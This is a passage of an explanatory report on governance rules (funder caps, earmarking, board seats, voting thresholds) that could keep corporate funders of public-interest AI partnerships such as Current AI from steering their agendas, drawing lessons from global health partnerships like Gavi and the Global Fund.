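# How industry-funded public interest AI partnerships can avoid agenda capture

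## What agenda capture means and why global health is the comparison

Current AI is a non-profit partnership that funds artificial intelligence projects meant to serve the public. The French government, several charitable foundations, Google and the software company Salesforce launched it in Paris in February 2025 with $400 million. The MacArthur Foundation's launch statement, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), lists AI auditing among the partnership's main areas of work. Google and Salesforce both sell AI systems of the kind a public-interest auditor would examine. Which governance rules can keep funders like these from deciding what the partnership works on?

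Health organisations have faced a version of this problem since about 2000, when governments, foundations and companies began to sit on the same boards in large numbers. Most of the evidence about which rules work comes from these organisations.

### What agenda capture is

Agenda capture happens when a funder's interests, rather than the stated mission, determine which work a partnership does, delays or never considers. Work that is never considered is the hardest to detect, because a programme officer who expects a funder to dislike a proposal may never write it, leaving no vote, minutes or rejected application for an outsider to find. A public-private partnership is a standing body that public and private members govern jointly. In health, some have companies on the board and some do not.

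Agenda capture occurs when research questions are chosen, which makes it a separate problem from biased results. Grundy, Imahori and colleagues (2023), in *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research*, describe a "funding effect" across many fields: industry-sponsored studies more often reach conclusions that favour the sponsor, whatever the quality of their methods. For agenda capture, *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites work by Fabbri and colleagues on projects sponsored by the food industry, of which 40% dealt with lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10% with highly processed food. Even if every project were sound, a health ministry that relied on them would learn far more about exercise than about highly processed food. The two shares alone do not show what the same researchers would have studied with other funding. Safeguards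 against biased results, such as publishing the protocol in advance, do not correct for questions that were never studied.

Regulatory capture, the more familiar term, concerns the state. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as industry influence on policymakers that results in a policy outcome against the public interest. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses "corporate capture" for the process by which regulation and public bodies come to act for corporations rather than people. A partnership makes no law, so it cannot suffer regulatory capture in this sense, but it can contribute to it. The 2024 paper includes indirect routes, in which companies influence academics or think tanks who then influence officials. For example, agenda capture would lead to regulatory capture if funders kept audit methods that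 were awkward for them off a partnership's list and a regulator then adopted the methods on it.

The two-part definition is useful because it distinguishes influence from capture. Wei and colleagues stress that some industry participation in policy is inevitable and even desirable, since companies know things that officials do not. The same is true of partnerships. A company that proposes a project and persuades its partners to adopt it has not captured the agenda if the project serves the mission.

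An organisation's own staff can also start a change of mission. *From stockpiles to COVAX* (de Bengy Puyvallée, 2024) describes how Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for poorer countries, moved from childhood immunisation into pandemic preparedness largely on proposals from its staff. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, they wrote a report in under eight weeks proposing a vaccine stockpile, and the board approved $300 million for it. Donors then became more interested in preparedness, so it is hard to tell how far the later steps reflected staff ambition or donor preferences.

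### Three levers

A funder can influence a partnership's agenda through the board, conditions on its money, and the procedure for choosing priorities. Governance rules apply to the same three areas.

On the board, the number of seats matters, and so does who chooses the people to fill them. A constituency seat belongs to a group, such as donors, companies or patients, and that group chooses its occupant. Someone the companies choose can expect to lose the seat if they vote against the companies' wishes. Someone with the same career whom the whole board chooses for their knowledge of the industry has less reason to fear this.

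In global health, core funding can be spent on any part of the recipient's mission, while earmarked funding is tied by the donor to a named programme, topic or project. The World Health Organization (WHO) sorts its voluntary contributions into three grades of flexibility: core money, over which it has full discretion; thematic money, which leaves it some flexibility; and specified money, which it must spend on a particular programme within a set time. In 2022–23, 87% of these contributions were specified and 6.6% were core.

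Some arrangements fall in between. UN CEB's *Data Standards for UN System Wide reporting of financial data* (2023) classifies a contribution to a pooled fund as earmarked because the fund has a defined purpose. Yet the donors' money is combined, and a UN-led body picks the projects. For agenda capture, the detail to look for is who picks the projects once the money has arrived.

An in-kind contribution is support in goods or services instead of cash, such as computing time, staff or data. The UN rules also divide these gifts into untied and earmarked ones. If a cloud company gives a partnership a million hours of computing to use on any project it likes, the gift works much like core funding. If the company approves each project, the gift is earmarked, whatever the donor calls it. Canadian cannabis research is an extreme case of dependence on in-kind supplies. Researchers may not run clinical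 trials with products from ordinary shops, so they need the companies to provide the drug, and Grundy and colleagues conclude that the rules prevent independent evaluation of these products. An auditor who could test an AI model only with its maker's permission would be in much the same position.

Two further rules are a funder cap, which limits the share of the budget that one funder may supply, and a sector cap, which limits the share that one industry may supply. The difference matters when companies share interests. Five AI firms that each gave 15% of the budget would all meet a 20% funder cap, but together they would supply 75% of the budget.

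AI organisations already use some of these tools. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, the non-profit Partnership on AI treats its primary corporate funding as general support with no earmark, to keep corporate funders from having undue influence on its agenda. This rule covers the conditions on a gift, but a company can still decline to give again.

Setting priorities gets less attention than the other two levers, perhaps because it looks like administration. To turn a mission into a list of projects, staff can draft the list, outside experts can rank open applications, or donors can choose from a menu. Boards mostly decide among the options that reach them, so whoever draws up those options has considerable power, as Gavi's Ebola report illustrates. A funder with no board seat and no earmarked funding can still influence priorities by helping to write the call for proposals.

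Two kinds of institution active in AI have their own versions of these levers. One is the open-source foundation, a non-profit that sets the rules for software whose code anyone may use and change, and holds assets such as the software's name and trademarks. Companies that build products on the code often pay much of the foundation's costs and employ many of the programmers.

A data commons is a shared collection of data that many parties may use under common rules, and its advocates differ on who should make those rules. *Data commons* describes the commons as communities that "collectively and sustainably govern data". The GovLab's *Launch* (2025) describes them more loosely, as "collaboratively governed ecosystems" for sharing data across sectors. The Open Data Policy Lab, which works on this looser version, is a collaboration between The GovLab, a research centre, and Microsoft, as The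 GovLab's *Why Responsible Data Access will determine the Future of AI* openly states.

In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) distinguishes open access from a commons. The distinction comes from Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for work on how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and water. Under open access, anyone may take from the resource without restriction. In a commons, a defined community holds the decision rights, and most people affected by the rules can help change them, so free downloads alone do not make a dataset a commons. Copying a dataset does not use it up, but the labour of curating, documenting and hosting it is scarce, and whoever pays for that labour gains influence over what the dataset contains. Tarkowski and Warso (2024), in *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*, argue that commons rules can make shared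 training data resilient to capture by commercial interests, but they propose a design and do not test it.

### Why global health, and where it differs

Global health partnerships multiplied from about the year 2000 as an alternative to WHO, which critics thought too political, bureaucratic and inefficient. New philanthropic money helped them multiply, according to research cited in *The landscape of public-private partnerships in global health governance* (Shipton, 2025). De Bengy Puyvallée describes the original idea as a lean alliance of public and private partners with one clear objective. Many of the alliances did not stay lean, including Gavi, which began with a handful of people in a basement of the UN children's agency and now has more than 600 staff.

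Global health partnerships give designers of AI partnerships a long and varied record to learn from. Some boards include companies and others exclude them, and funding terms range from core funding to tightly earmarked money. Several partnerships have lasted long enough to face a hostile supplier or a change of government in a donor country. The partnerships also publish enough that Shipton could establish who governs 73 of them from websites, reports and governing documents. There will be less public information about some new AI funding. Digital Journal's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is setting up its charitable fund as a limited liability company that it wholly owns. A non-profit foundation would have to publish its tax returns and spend at least a set proportion of its assets every year.

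The main weakness of the comparison is that the funders differ. In the health partnerships researchers have studied, the funders are mostly states and foundations. Companies are often suppliers that develop the drug or sell the vaccine. Companies and industry associations hold only 13% of the board seats Shipton counted. A supplier's interests in a good price, large orders and control of its patents are fairly easy to identify. They conflict with the partnership's mission mostly at the contract stage, over terms that a contract can settle.

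An AI company may compete with the partnership it funds, use what it produces, or come under its scrutiny. *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Current AI's plan to build a free public alternative to privately owned models, with funding from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, among others. A company that pays for a data commons may also train its products on that data. Funders can come under scrutiny because Current AI's launch programme includes auditing and systems to measure AI's social and environmental impact.

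A vaccine maker seldom loses when a partnership vaccinates more children, but an AI company that helps fund a rival to its product, or an audit of it, may lose if the partnership succeeds. The company can avoid that outcome without opposing anything at a board meeting, as long as the money goes to projects that don't threaten its business. Linguistic diversity, another of Current AI's focus areas, shows how hard such cases are to judge. Datasets in neglected languages would help a farmer whose language current AI handles poorly, and they would also fill a gap in the funders' training data. When a funder is also the subject of the research, the nearest health precedents are studies funded by food, drug and cannabis companies, rather than partnerships.

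### How to tell whether a mission was kept

Asking insiders whether a funder steered them is a weak method, because researchers may not notice what shapes their questions. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that studies disagree on whether ties to industry skew academic research, and that the earlier ones all rest on surveys, interviews or case studies. It is better to look at what the organisation did, and outsiders can see three things.

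The plainest test of agenda capture is whether a partnership's work matches the need its founders set out to serve. Shipton found that only two of the 73 partnerships address non-communicable diseases, such as diabetes and heart disease, which account for 35% of the disease burden in low-income countries, 53% in lower-middle-income countries and 76% in upper-middle-income ones. This gap follows the pattern of global health funding. It doesn't show that any single partnership has been captured, since one that exists to fight malaria keeps to its mission by ignoring diabetes. The test works best where the founding documents name a need that somebody else measures, which puts AI partnerships at a disadvantage. Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, reported that Current AI's purpose was to create "public goods" in AI. No agency publishes statistics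 on missing public goods in AI to compare with its grants.

An independent body will also eventually make decisions that a funder dislikes, such as giving a grant to the funder's rival or publishing an unwelcome finding. If it has made none, the funder's interests may have matched the body's mission, or staff may have learned what not to propose. A young organisation has had few chances to make such decisions, so this test takes years to become informative.

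The most demanding evidence is a commitment that a partnership kept after a funder or supplier objected. Partnerships make commitments in advance, for example in an access policy, which sets the rules on price, supply, licensing and publication for whatever the partnership pays to develop. Such a commitment is easy to keep until a company with something to lose asks for an exception, so the partnership's response is better evidence than the policy's wording. The public sees only some of these disputes, because many objections stay private, and those that become public are probably the ones in which somebody resisted.

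Even a clear pass on all three would not establish the cause. Nobody has randomly assigned governance rules to partnerships, and the boards that adopt strict rules may already have been independent. Each method therefore supports different conclusions. Theory can explain how a rule would work if people followed their incentives. A count of board seats shows who may vote but not who prevails. Figures on money flows show what donors prefer, but not what the recipient would have done with unrestricted money. Studies of sponsored research can compare topics across funders, but sponsors may seek out scientists who already share their interests. A case study can follow a dispute from objection to outcome, so it comes closest to showing a rule at work, though only in one organisation at one time.

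## How a funder can steer a partnership: the theory

Almost forty years before global health partnerships multiplied, American political scientists were arguing about influence that leaves no record. To learn who ran New Haven, Robert Dahl studied actual decisions and rated people by how often they got a policy adopted over opposition or blocked someone else's. By that measure, the city's business leaders had little influence. The Citizens Action Commission, a panel of prominent residents that advised on rebuilding the city, neither started nor vetoed proposals in its dealings with the mayor, Richard Lee.

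Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, read the same facts differently. Dahl had noticed that Lee was good at estimating what the commission would support or reject. The commission's silence might mean that it was weak, or equally that it was "so powerful that Lee ventured nothing it would find worth quarreling with". Dahl could not tell which, because he looked only at proposals that somebody had made.

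The following year, Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, used "nondecision-making" for the practice of limiting decisions to safe issues. A nondecision differs from a decision to do nothing, which requires someone to raise the matter. In their example, school administrators in a small American town had serious grievances but never voiced them, because they knew the town's rural values and its habit of settling every issue by unanimous vote, and expected to lose.

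Bachrach and Baratz also define power strictly. A has power over B when the two want different things and B complies for fear of losing something it values more than what it gives up by complying. If a sentry orders a man in uniform to halt, and the man stops because he believes soldiers should obey sentries, the gun is irrelevant and the sentry has exercised no power over him. If an intruder ignores the order and the sentry shoots him, the sentry has used force, which means the threat failed. A funder who walks out of a partnership has, in this sense, failed to get its way. The number of funders who have left is therefore a poor measure of funders' influence.

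One objection is that nobody can observe a nondecision. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) adds that the concept mixes up covert control by particular people with a general bias in how a community works. Bachrach and Baratz had already answered the first objection by pointing out that the neglected issue can still be observed. In a partnership, such an issue would be a documented need that fits the mission but never reached the board. Finding one would show that something kept the issue out, but not that a funder did, so the second objection still stands.

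### Why control over money becomes control over choices

Resource dependence theory helps explain how much an organisation should fear losing a resource. In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) built the theory on the sociologist Richard Emerson's idea that B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. That dependence rises with how much A wants what B controls and falls with how easily A can get it elsewhere. On this view, power belongs to a relationship, so a rich company has little power over a partnership that could replace its money next month.

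Jaquette's university lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, list three factors that determine how much one organisation depends on another: the importance of the resource, the supplier's discretion over it, and the lack of alternatives. Every organisation needs electricity, but the electric company has little discretion because it cannot simply refuse to sell it. It therefore has little say in what its customers do. A funder bound by a long contract is in a similar position until the contract ends.

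The importance of a resource depends on its size and its criticality, Pfeffer and Salancik's term for how well the organisation could function without it. For example, a cloud company might supply computing time worth 5% of a partnership's budget, without which no project could run. Under a funder cap measured in money, the company would count as a minor contributor, although it could stop all the work.

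Pfeffer and Salancik tested the idea on companies that sold to governments. In Israel, managers whose companies made a larger share of their sales to the government said they would give up more profit to invest in a development area it had created. American defence contractors that depended more on government replied more positively to women seeking jobs, at a time when the law required affirmative action. Both results are correlations, and in both cases the government was pushing for something the public might want.

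Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, judged the theory well confirmed overall. Davis and Cobb (2009), also in *Resource Dependence Theory*, are more critical of the original evidence on mergers and boards because it compared whole industries instead of firms. Pfeffer and Salancik reported patterns in how often competitors shared directors, although American law has banned the practice since 1914. This is probably because their industry categories were so broad that they grouped drug makers with paint makers. The general claim that dependence leads to compliance is better supported than the detailed claims about boards.

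### When several funders share one agent

Both theories are easiest to apply to one funder and one recipient. Principal-agent theory covers a party (the principal) who delegates work to another (the agent) and cannot fully observe or control what the agent does. In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) extended it to several principals who independently try to influence the same agent. In another article that year, they described parties who voluntarily give one agent the right to make certain decisions, as producers do when they sell through the same broker. A partnership with several donors has this structure.

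Their main result is that the principals induce whatever action they end up with at the lowest total cost, but that action may be the wrong one, even for them. Acting separately, they reach an efficient choice only if they could have colluded to get the ideal action at the ideal cost, as though the agent's hidden behaviour posed no problem. "Efficient" here refers only to the parties in the model. A farmer who needs a speech tool in her own language pays nothing into the partnership, so she is not one of the principals, and an arrangement could be efficient for every funder and still neglect her.

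An agent has more freedom when its principals disagree. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, explain that donors who want different things struggle to agree on disciplining the staff. Jaquette, in *Resource Dependence Theory Part II, Managing Dependence on External Organizations*, adds that an organisation can play its funders off against each other by telling one that its request would breach another's demands. It loses this freedom when its funders agree. Governments may want different things from a health agency, but AI companies are likely to have the same view of a strict audit.

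In *Delegation to International Organizations*, Nielson and Tierney (2003) treat long chains of delegation as a further problem. A company may fund a partnership, which funds a university, which hires a team. Each link weakens the company's direct control but also adds someone who worries about getting the next grant.

### Four routes of influence

A funder can steer a partnership by choosing topics, without objecting to any of its work. It offers money for one theme, the partnership accepts, and staff hired for that theme produce results and further proposals on it. Pfeffer and Salancik expected the units that bring in scarce resources to gain a larger say in an organisation's decisions. Jaquette gives the example of the University of Arizona, where federal grants for science and engineering were the largest source of money and prestige, and the faculty who won them had more influence than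 their colleagues. The funded theme can therefore shape how a partnership uses its core funding, even if nobody cuts another programme to make room for it. Sridhar (2012), in *Who Sets the Global Health Research Agenda?*, describes earmarking as a way for donors to define a separate mandate without working through an organisation's governing bodies.

A veto comes later, when a proposal has reached the people who decide. Its strength depends on the voting rule. If a board works by consensus, one seat can stop a project. Under majority voting, a funder with one seat in ten needs allies to block a project, though it can still refuse to supply the data or computing time the project needs. Davis and Cobb describe inviting a funder onto a board as "trading sovereignty for support". The hope is that a representative who helps govern the organisation will come to care about its survival. The seat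 may therefore change the funder as well as the partnership, and theory does not show which effect is larger.

Self-censorship happens earlier, when a programme officer doesn't write a proposal because they expect the funder to dislike it and fear the consequences. The funder may never learn of the idea, as in Lee's New Haven. Bachrach and Baratz mention a "rule of misanticipated reactions", in which people give way to a wish that the other party never had or never meant to enforce. A funder can therefore cause self-censorship without doing anything wrong.

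Framing happens before anyone has a particular project in mind. For example, a partnership might want to fund work on AI safety, and the companies on its advisory group, which have the most experience, might define safety as how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests. Staff would write the call for proposals around that definition, and a team that studies how employers use AI to monitor workers would see no place for itself and not apply. Everyone involved may sincerely agree with the definition. In Bachrach and Baratz's terms, this is authority, or manipulation if the companies disguised their purpose, but it is not power, because nobody feared a loss. They also allowed that a dominant group may be unaware of its dominance. Staff can frame matters too. Heinzel and colleagues point out that donors rely on staff for information and that staff can choose what to emphasise.

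Rules that make staff less afraid of the funder withdrawing should reduce self-censorship and weaken vetoes backed by a threat to leave. They can do little about framing, because staff who see the problem as the funder does aren't adopting that view out of fear.

### A small model of withdrawal

Suppose a partnership has an annual budget of 100, and staff are considering a project that a funder dislikes. The project would do more good than the next-best use of the same money, and the extra good equals what 20 units of budget normally do. Staff believe that going ahead would raise the chance of the funder leaving by 50 percentage points, and that finding a replacement would take a year. The expected loss is that added chance multiplied by the money the funder would have given during the year. Staff drop the project if the expected loss is more than 20.

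| Arrangement | Money at risk | Expected loss | The project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder supplies 60 | 60 | 30 | Dropped |
| One funder, capped at 25 | 25 | 12.5 | Goes ahead |
| Three firms supply 20 each, and one objects | 20 | 10 | Goes ahead |
| Three firms supply 20 each, and all object | 60 | 30 | Dropped |
| One funder supplies 60, and the partnership has 30 in reserve | 30 | 15 | Goes ahead |
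| One funder supplies 60 through three pledges of 20, and one pledge expires each year | 20 | 10 | Goes ahead |
| One funder, capped at 25, whom it would take three years to replace | 75 | 37.5 | Dropped |

The tipping point is the value of the project divided by the added chance of withdrawal, here 20 / 0.5 = 40. A funder who supplies more than 40 can stop this project without saying anything. If staff thought withdrawal was certain, the tipping point would fall to 20, and a cap of 25, which the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative uses, would not protect the project. That cap would also fail to protect a project worth only 10, even at a 50% chance. The choice of cap therefore determines how valuable a project must be to be safe.

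A cap on single funders does not protect the partnership from the three firms, even if they do not conspire. If each has a 50% chance of leaving, the expected loss is 30 whether they decide separately or together. Acting together raises the chance of losing the whole 60 from 12.5% to 50%, which matters to a partnership that could not survive that loss. But a shared dislike of the project is enough to stop it without any coordination, so only a sector cap addresses the problem. In this example, the sector cap would have to be 40 or lower.

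The table makes reserves look better than they are, because the 30 belongs to the partnership and spending it to fill a gap leaves less for later work. Reserves mainly help by giving the partnership time. If it can pay its staff while it looks for a new funder, it avoids abandoning projects halfway, which does more damage than the missing money alone.

Multi-year pledges also give staff time to replace a funder. When an offended funder lets the first of its three pledges lapse, staff have a year to start replacing the second and two years for the third. A single three-year pledge of 60 a year protects them less evenly. They can safely approve an awkward project in the first year, but in the last year the whole 60 is up for renewal, as in the first row of the table. The last row shows why the speed of replacement matters as much as the cap. A capped funder that takes three years to replace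 is more dangerous than an uncapped one that takes one year.

The 50% is what staff believe, and experience can change it. According to Nienhüser, organisations that comply invite further demands, because funders take past success as a sign that the next attempt will work. But Bachrach and Baratz note that people stop believing a threat that is repeated and never carried out. A partnership that has defied a funder once and kept its funding has good reason to use a lower figure next time.

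If the numbers are right, dropping the project in the first row serves the mission, because staff give up 20 to avoid an expected loss of 30. Urging them to be braver is therefore no solution, and the partnership has to change the numbers. The same reasoning, applied one project at a time, can empty a programme. If two such projects come up and the funder is no more likely to leave over both than over one, the projects are together worth 40 against an expected loss of 30. Both should go ahead, but staff who judge them separately will drop each in turn. Staff may also count the loss more heavily than is right for the mission, since their own jobs are at stake. If they count it double, they will treat the expected loss as 25 even with the funder capped at 25, and drop a project worth 20.

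### The case for letting funders steer

Principal-agent theorists worry about the opposite failure, in which agents with too little supervision work less hard or pursue their own goals. Gavi's staff-led move into pandemic preparedness shows that an organisation can change direction without much outside pressure. Sridhar criticises earmarking but accepts that donors had reasons for it. WHO's regional structure made tight control of its budget impossible in practice, while Gavi and the Global Fund, which finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, published detailed accounts of their spending. Sridhar also thinks the new funding pushed WHO and the World Bank to consider reform.

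Funder control can also hurt a project. Heinzel and colleagues found that earmarked development projects performed worse, and they argue that earmarked money brings extra reporting and evaluation, which takes staff away from problems on the ground. Their donors were mostly governments, so the finding is evidence about the effects of supervision but only weak evidence about companies.

A company's knowledge can also improve a partnership's decisions. The company may have tried a method and abandoned it, or know that a dataset the partnership plans to build already exists. In the model, suppose staff value a project at 20 but the company knows it is worth 5. Dropping the project is then a gain, and staff who have learned to discount every company objection will waste money on it. This argument rests on plausibility, since none of these theories provides evidence that company advice leads partnerships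 to choose better projects.

Bachrach and Baratz's idea of authority offers a way to separate a company's knowledge from its threats. They take from the political theorist Carl Friedrich the view that a statement has authority when someone could back it with reasons that make sense in terms of the listener's own values. By that standard, a company's objection to a project is useful information if it would convince a reader with nothing to lose, and pressure if it convinces only people who depend on the company's money. A partnership could ask companies to put their objections and reasons in writing, and people whose jobs do not depend on the companies could judge them.

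A cap on any one funder's share can lose a partnership more work than it protects. In the earlier example, the largest funder supplies 60 and the others supply 40. If the board imposes a 25% cap and no new funder comes forward, the largest funder may give only 13.3, a quarter of the new total of 53.3. The budget falls by almost half, so the partnership loses work worth about 47 a year. For the partnership to come out ahead, the cap would have to rescue more than two projects a year worth 20 each. A cap makes sense where replacement funders exist or where the board phases it in while it looks for them.

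### Predictions for the evidence

If control follows resources, the share of board seats that companies hold should be a weak guide to what a partnership does. Pfeffer and Salancik expected boards to reflect the resources an organisation needs, so the largest funders should tend to hold seats, and the number of seats they hold would partly measure dependence on their money. Seats should matter in their own right mainly where one member can block a decision. Comparing partnerships that take similar amounts of company money but have different boards would test this prediction. If their project choices differ consistently, the prediction is wrong.

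If donors earmark money to steer an organisation, that money is likely to go to different topics from its core money, in line with the donors' interests. If they earmark mainly to keep track of their spending, both kinds of money are likely to go to much the same topics, though the earmarked money would probably involve more paperwork.

In the model, a partnership drops a project that a funder dislikes once that funder's share of the budget passes a threshold. The threshold is higher for more valuable projects, so as one funder, or several with the same interest, supplies more of the budget, a partnership should lose its unwelcome projects gradually, starting with the least valuable. Partnerships with large reserves, long pledges or replacement funders ready should lose fewer at the same level of concentration. If partnerships that rely on one funder approve as many projects unwelcome to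 it as those with many funders do, fear of losing funding probably doesn't drive their choices.

An independent panel should fund more projects that the funder dislikes, because its members have less to lose. The effect should be smaller if the funder helped write the call for proposals, because researchers will not have submitted the projects it would dislike. The effect should also fade if funders respond by leaving, so the panel's independence is hard to sustain without limits on how much of the funding any one industry supplies.

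## Who sits on the boards of global health partnerships

Researchers have good reason to start with board seats, because most partnerships publish the names of their board members. According to resource dependence theory, however, board seats are a weak guide to what a partnership does.

### Counting the seats

Shipton began with 265 candidate partnerships and kept the 73 that met five conditions: an explicit health goal, work in more than one country, a governing body, at least one public and one private member on that body, and signs of current activity. In mid-2024 Shipton recorded who sat on each board and found that 630 governments, companies, charities and other actors held 1,001 seats. The count excludes observers. It also excludes chief executives and other staff with board seats, because Shipton follows principal-agent theory and treats the board as the principal and the staff as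 its agent.

"Private" here covers charities and foundations as well as companies. Shipton sorts the 73 into four types:

- In 45 "trio" partnerships, public bodies, companies and non-profits all have seats. Gavi and the Global Fund are examples.
- In 21 "civil society" partnerships, public bodies and non-profits have seats and companies have none. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative is one.
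- In two "business" partnerships, public bodies sit only with companies or industry associations.
- In five "super" partnerships, other partnerships hold at least a fifth of the seats.

Governments hold 29% of all seats, the largest share. Companies and industry associations hold 136 seats, or 13.6% (Shipton rounds this to 13% in one place and 14% in another). Civil society organisations hold 11%, and groups that represent affected people, such as those living with HIV, hold 2%. The company share is small partly because 21 of the partnerships have no companies by definition. On the other 52 boards, companies and their associations hold an average of about 19% of the seats.

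Shipton found that members from high-income countries hold 69% of board seats, or 556 of the 811 seats classified by income level. That total excludes seats held by international organisations, industry associations and other partnerships. On the average board, members from high-income countries hold 57% of seats. The imbalance is greater among companies, where firms from high-income countries hold 92 of the 112 seats and firms from low-income countries hold none.

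Companies held a much larger share in an earlier count. In *Civil society participation in global public private partnerships for health*, Storeng and de Bengy Puyvallée (2018) examined the websites of 18 large partnerships in late 2017 and classified the people in 274 board seats. On the average board, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and affected communities held 10.3% of the seats, and the private sector (meaning business) held 23.7%. The table compares each group's average share of board seats in the two studies.

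| Group | 73 partnerships, 2024 | 18 partnerships, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and industry associations | 13.8% | 23.7% |
| Civil society and affected communities | 13.0% | 10.3% |
| Governments | 24.7% | 21.4% |
| International organisations | 13.4% | 14.2% |
| Universities and research institutes | 14.5% | 14.9% |
| Foundations | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Independent members | 8.4% | No such category |
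| Others | 7.0% | 7.7% |

The studies roughly agree except on companies, where they differ by ten points, and on independent members. Storeng and de Bengy Puyvallée classified people by their current or most recent employer, so they would count a retired drug executive recruited for their expertise as private sector. Shipton would count the same person as independent if they represented no organisation. Even if every independent member in 2024 had come from business, the company share would rise only to 22%, and some certainly had not. The different definitions therefore explain at most part of the gap.

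The choice of partnerships probably explains much of the rest of the difference between the studies. Seven of the 18 partnerships develop or pay for new drugs, vaccines and tests, and partnerships of that kind recruit many of their board members from industry. People from business held four of the seven seats at the TB Alliance, which develops tuberculosis drugs, and half the seats at the Medicines for Malaria Venture, but only one in 20 at the Global Fund. The studies are also almost seven years apart, and boards change every few years. Because the studies cover different sets of partnerships, they cannot show whether companies lost seats in between.

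For agenda capture, the difference in definitions matters more than the ten points. An industry can replace a serving executive it chose, but not a retired one chosen by the whole board. Counting both as "private sector" therefore overstates the companies' formal control, while counting neither misses a shared outlook.

### Reserved seats for civil society

KFF, an American health policy research organisation, wrote *Civil Society Inclusion in a New Financial Intermediary Fund* while the World Bank was planning a new fund for pandemic preparedness. The paper compares 14 international institutions, mostly in health, on six measures of formal inclusion. It scores their rules rather than their current membership, because a partnership can have civil society members this year without any rule that guarantees them a place next year.

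The Global Fund, the Stop TB Partnership and the Global Partnership for Education met all six criteria. Gavi, the UN's AIDS programme (UNAIDS) and Unitaid, which helps bring new health products to poorer countries, met five. WHO, the RBM Partnership to End Malaria, and CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, met none. Six of the 14 institutions reserve board seats for civil society, and five of those six give the seats a vote. Four reserve 15% of their voting seats for civil society, while Gavi reserves one seat in 28.

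KFF also interviewed people who knew these boards, and they thought informal participation rarely had as much effect as a fixed seat. Many held or had held civil society seats, so they had some reason to value such seats. Jennifer Kates, one of KFF's authors, is now the alternate member for private foundations on the Global Fund's board, according to the Global Fund's *Board* page.

One counterexample from the interviews is the Global Financing Facility, hosted by the World Bank, which has no civil society members on the committee that allocates its money. Civil society members do sit on an advisory group that meets shortly before the committee, and one interviewee said this timing gives them some influence over funding.

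### Gavi: 28 seats and two ways to fill them

Gavi's *Board composition* (2026) divides the board's 28 seats into 18 for representatives, nine for independent individuals and one for the chief executive. Donor governments have five of the representative seats, and governments of countries that receive support have another five. The remaining eight go to other organisations and groups, including civil society and vaccine makers.

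The two main kinds of board seat differ in who chooses the member and who can remove them. Under Gavi's *Board and Board Committee Operating Procedures* (2020), each organisation or group with a seat chooses its own representative and may replace that person at any time. The board's Governance Committee can reject a candidate only if the person fails the minimum criteria or the group broke its own selection rules. For the independent seats, the committee itself finds and nominates people with skills the board needs, such as auditing, investment or fund-raising. No outside group can recall these members, but they depend on the existing board's committee for their nomination.

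Vaccine manufacturers in developing countries sell to Gavi's programmes and also help govern them through a constituency seat on Gavi's board. Under working procedures from their network, DCVMN (2014), the seat goes to the chief executive or a senior vice-president of a member company. The network's executive committee agrees on the person, and the seat rotates, at that time every three years.

A single representative can delay some of Gavi's decisions. The board can decide in writing, without a meeting, only if every voting member consents. For routine appointments it can use a faster procedure, which fails if anyone objects. A company representative could block either procedure, but the board could then consider the matter at a meeting. Removing a member requires the votes of three-quarters of the other members, and the group that member represented then chooses a replacement.

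Vaccine makers also held a seat on Gavi's Executive Committee, a smaller body of board members, from 2008. In 2012 they chose not to seek reappointment (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, *GAVI "strengthens governance structure"*, 2012). Afterwards the committee had 11 members. The Gates Foundation had one seat, and WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank shared two (Adams, *Amendments to Statutes and By-Laws*, 2012). The manufacturers kept their places on the full board, so neither Shipton's method nor that of Storeng and de Bengy Puyvallée would have detected the change.

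### The Global Fund: two groups, each with a veto

The bylaws of the Global Fund (2022) give 20 members a vote and divide them into two groups of ten. The donor group has eight seats for public donors, one for private foundations and one for the private sector. The implementer group has seven seats for developing countries, two for NGOs and one for people living with HIV or from communities affected by tuberculosis or malaria. Another eight members, including WHO and the executive director, have no vote.

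The board must first try to reach consensus. If it fails, any voting member can call a vote, and a motion passes only if two-thirds of the members present in each group support it. The Global Fund (2026) still applied this rule in February 2026, in its procedures for choosing a new executive director.

When all ten members of a group are present, a two-thirds majority takes seven votes, so four members can block a motion. When only six, seven or eight attend, three can block it. The board may not do business with fewer than six members from either group. The threshold depends on members present, not votes cast, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

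The private-sector member has one of the board's 20 votes and one of the donor group's ten, so it cannot pass or block a motion alone. It can force the board to vote by refusing to join a consensus. To block the motion, it needs three allies in the donor group at full attendance, or two if only six to eight of the group's members attend. Its vote changes the result only when the other objectors in the donor group are one vote short of blocking the motion.

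Civil society has a stronger position at the Global Fund, where it holds three seats and needs the support of only one developing country to block a motion. KFF's interviewees cited this as a key reason for its unusual influence there.

The two-group rule lets any four members of a group block a decision, whatever their reasons. At the Global Fund, companies have only one of the ten donor seats. In an AI partnership with the same design, AI companies might well be the main donors, and four of them could block an audit of their models even if the other 16 members wanted it. Designers who copy the rule would need to limit how many seats one industry can hold in a group.

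The bylaws also allow the board to approve motions without a vote if too few members object. Normally four objections from one group defeat such a motion, but defeating a motion to refuse funding takes four from each group. All ten implementers could object to a refusal and still lose under this procedure if fewer than four donors joined them.

Each group also has weaker protection when the board appoints its executive director. To avoid deadlock, the board follows a series of fallback rules it approved in 2017. If the final candidate fails under one rule, the board moves to the next. The table assumes all 20 members are present.

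| Stage | Votes needed to appoint | Fewest votes that block |
|---|---|---|
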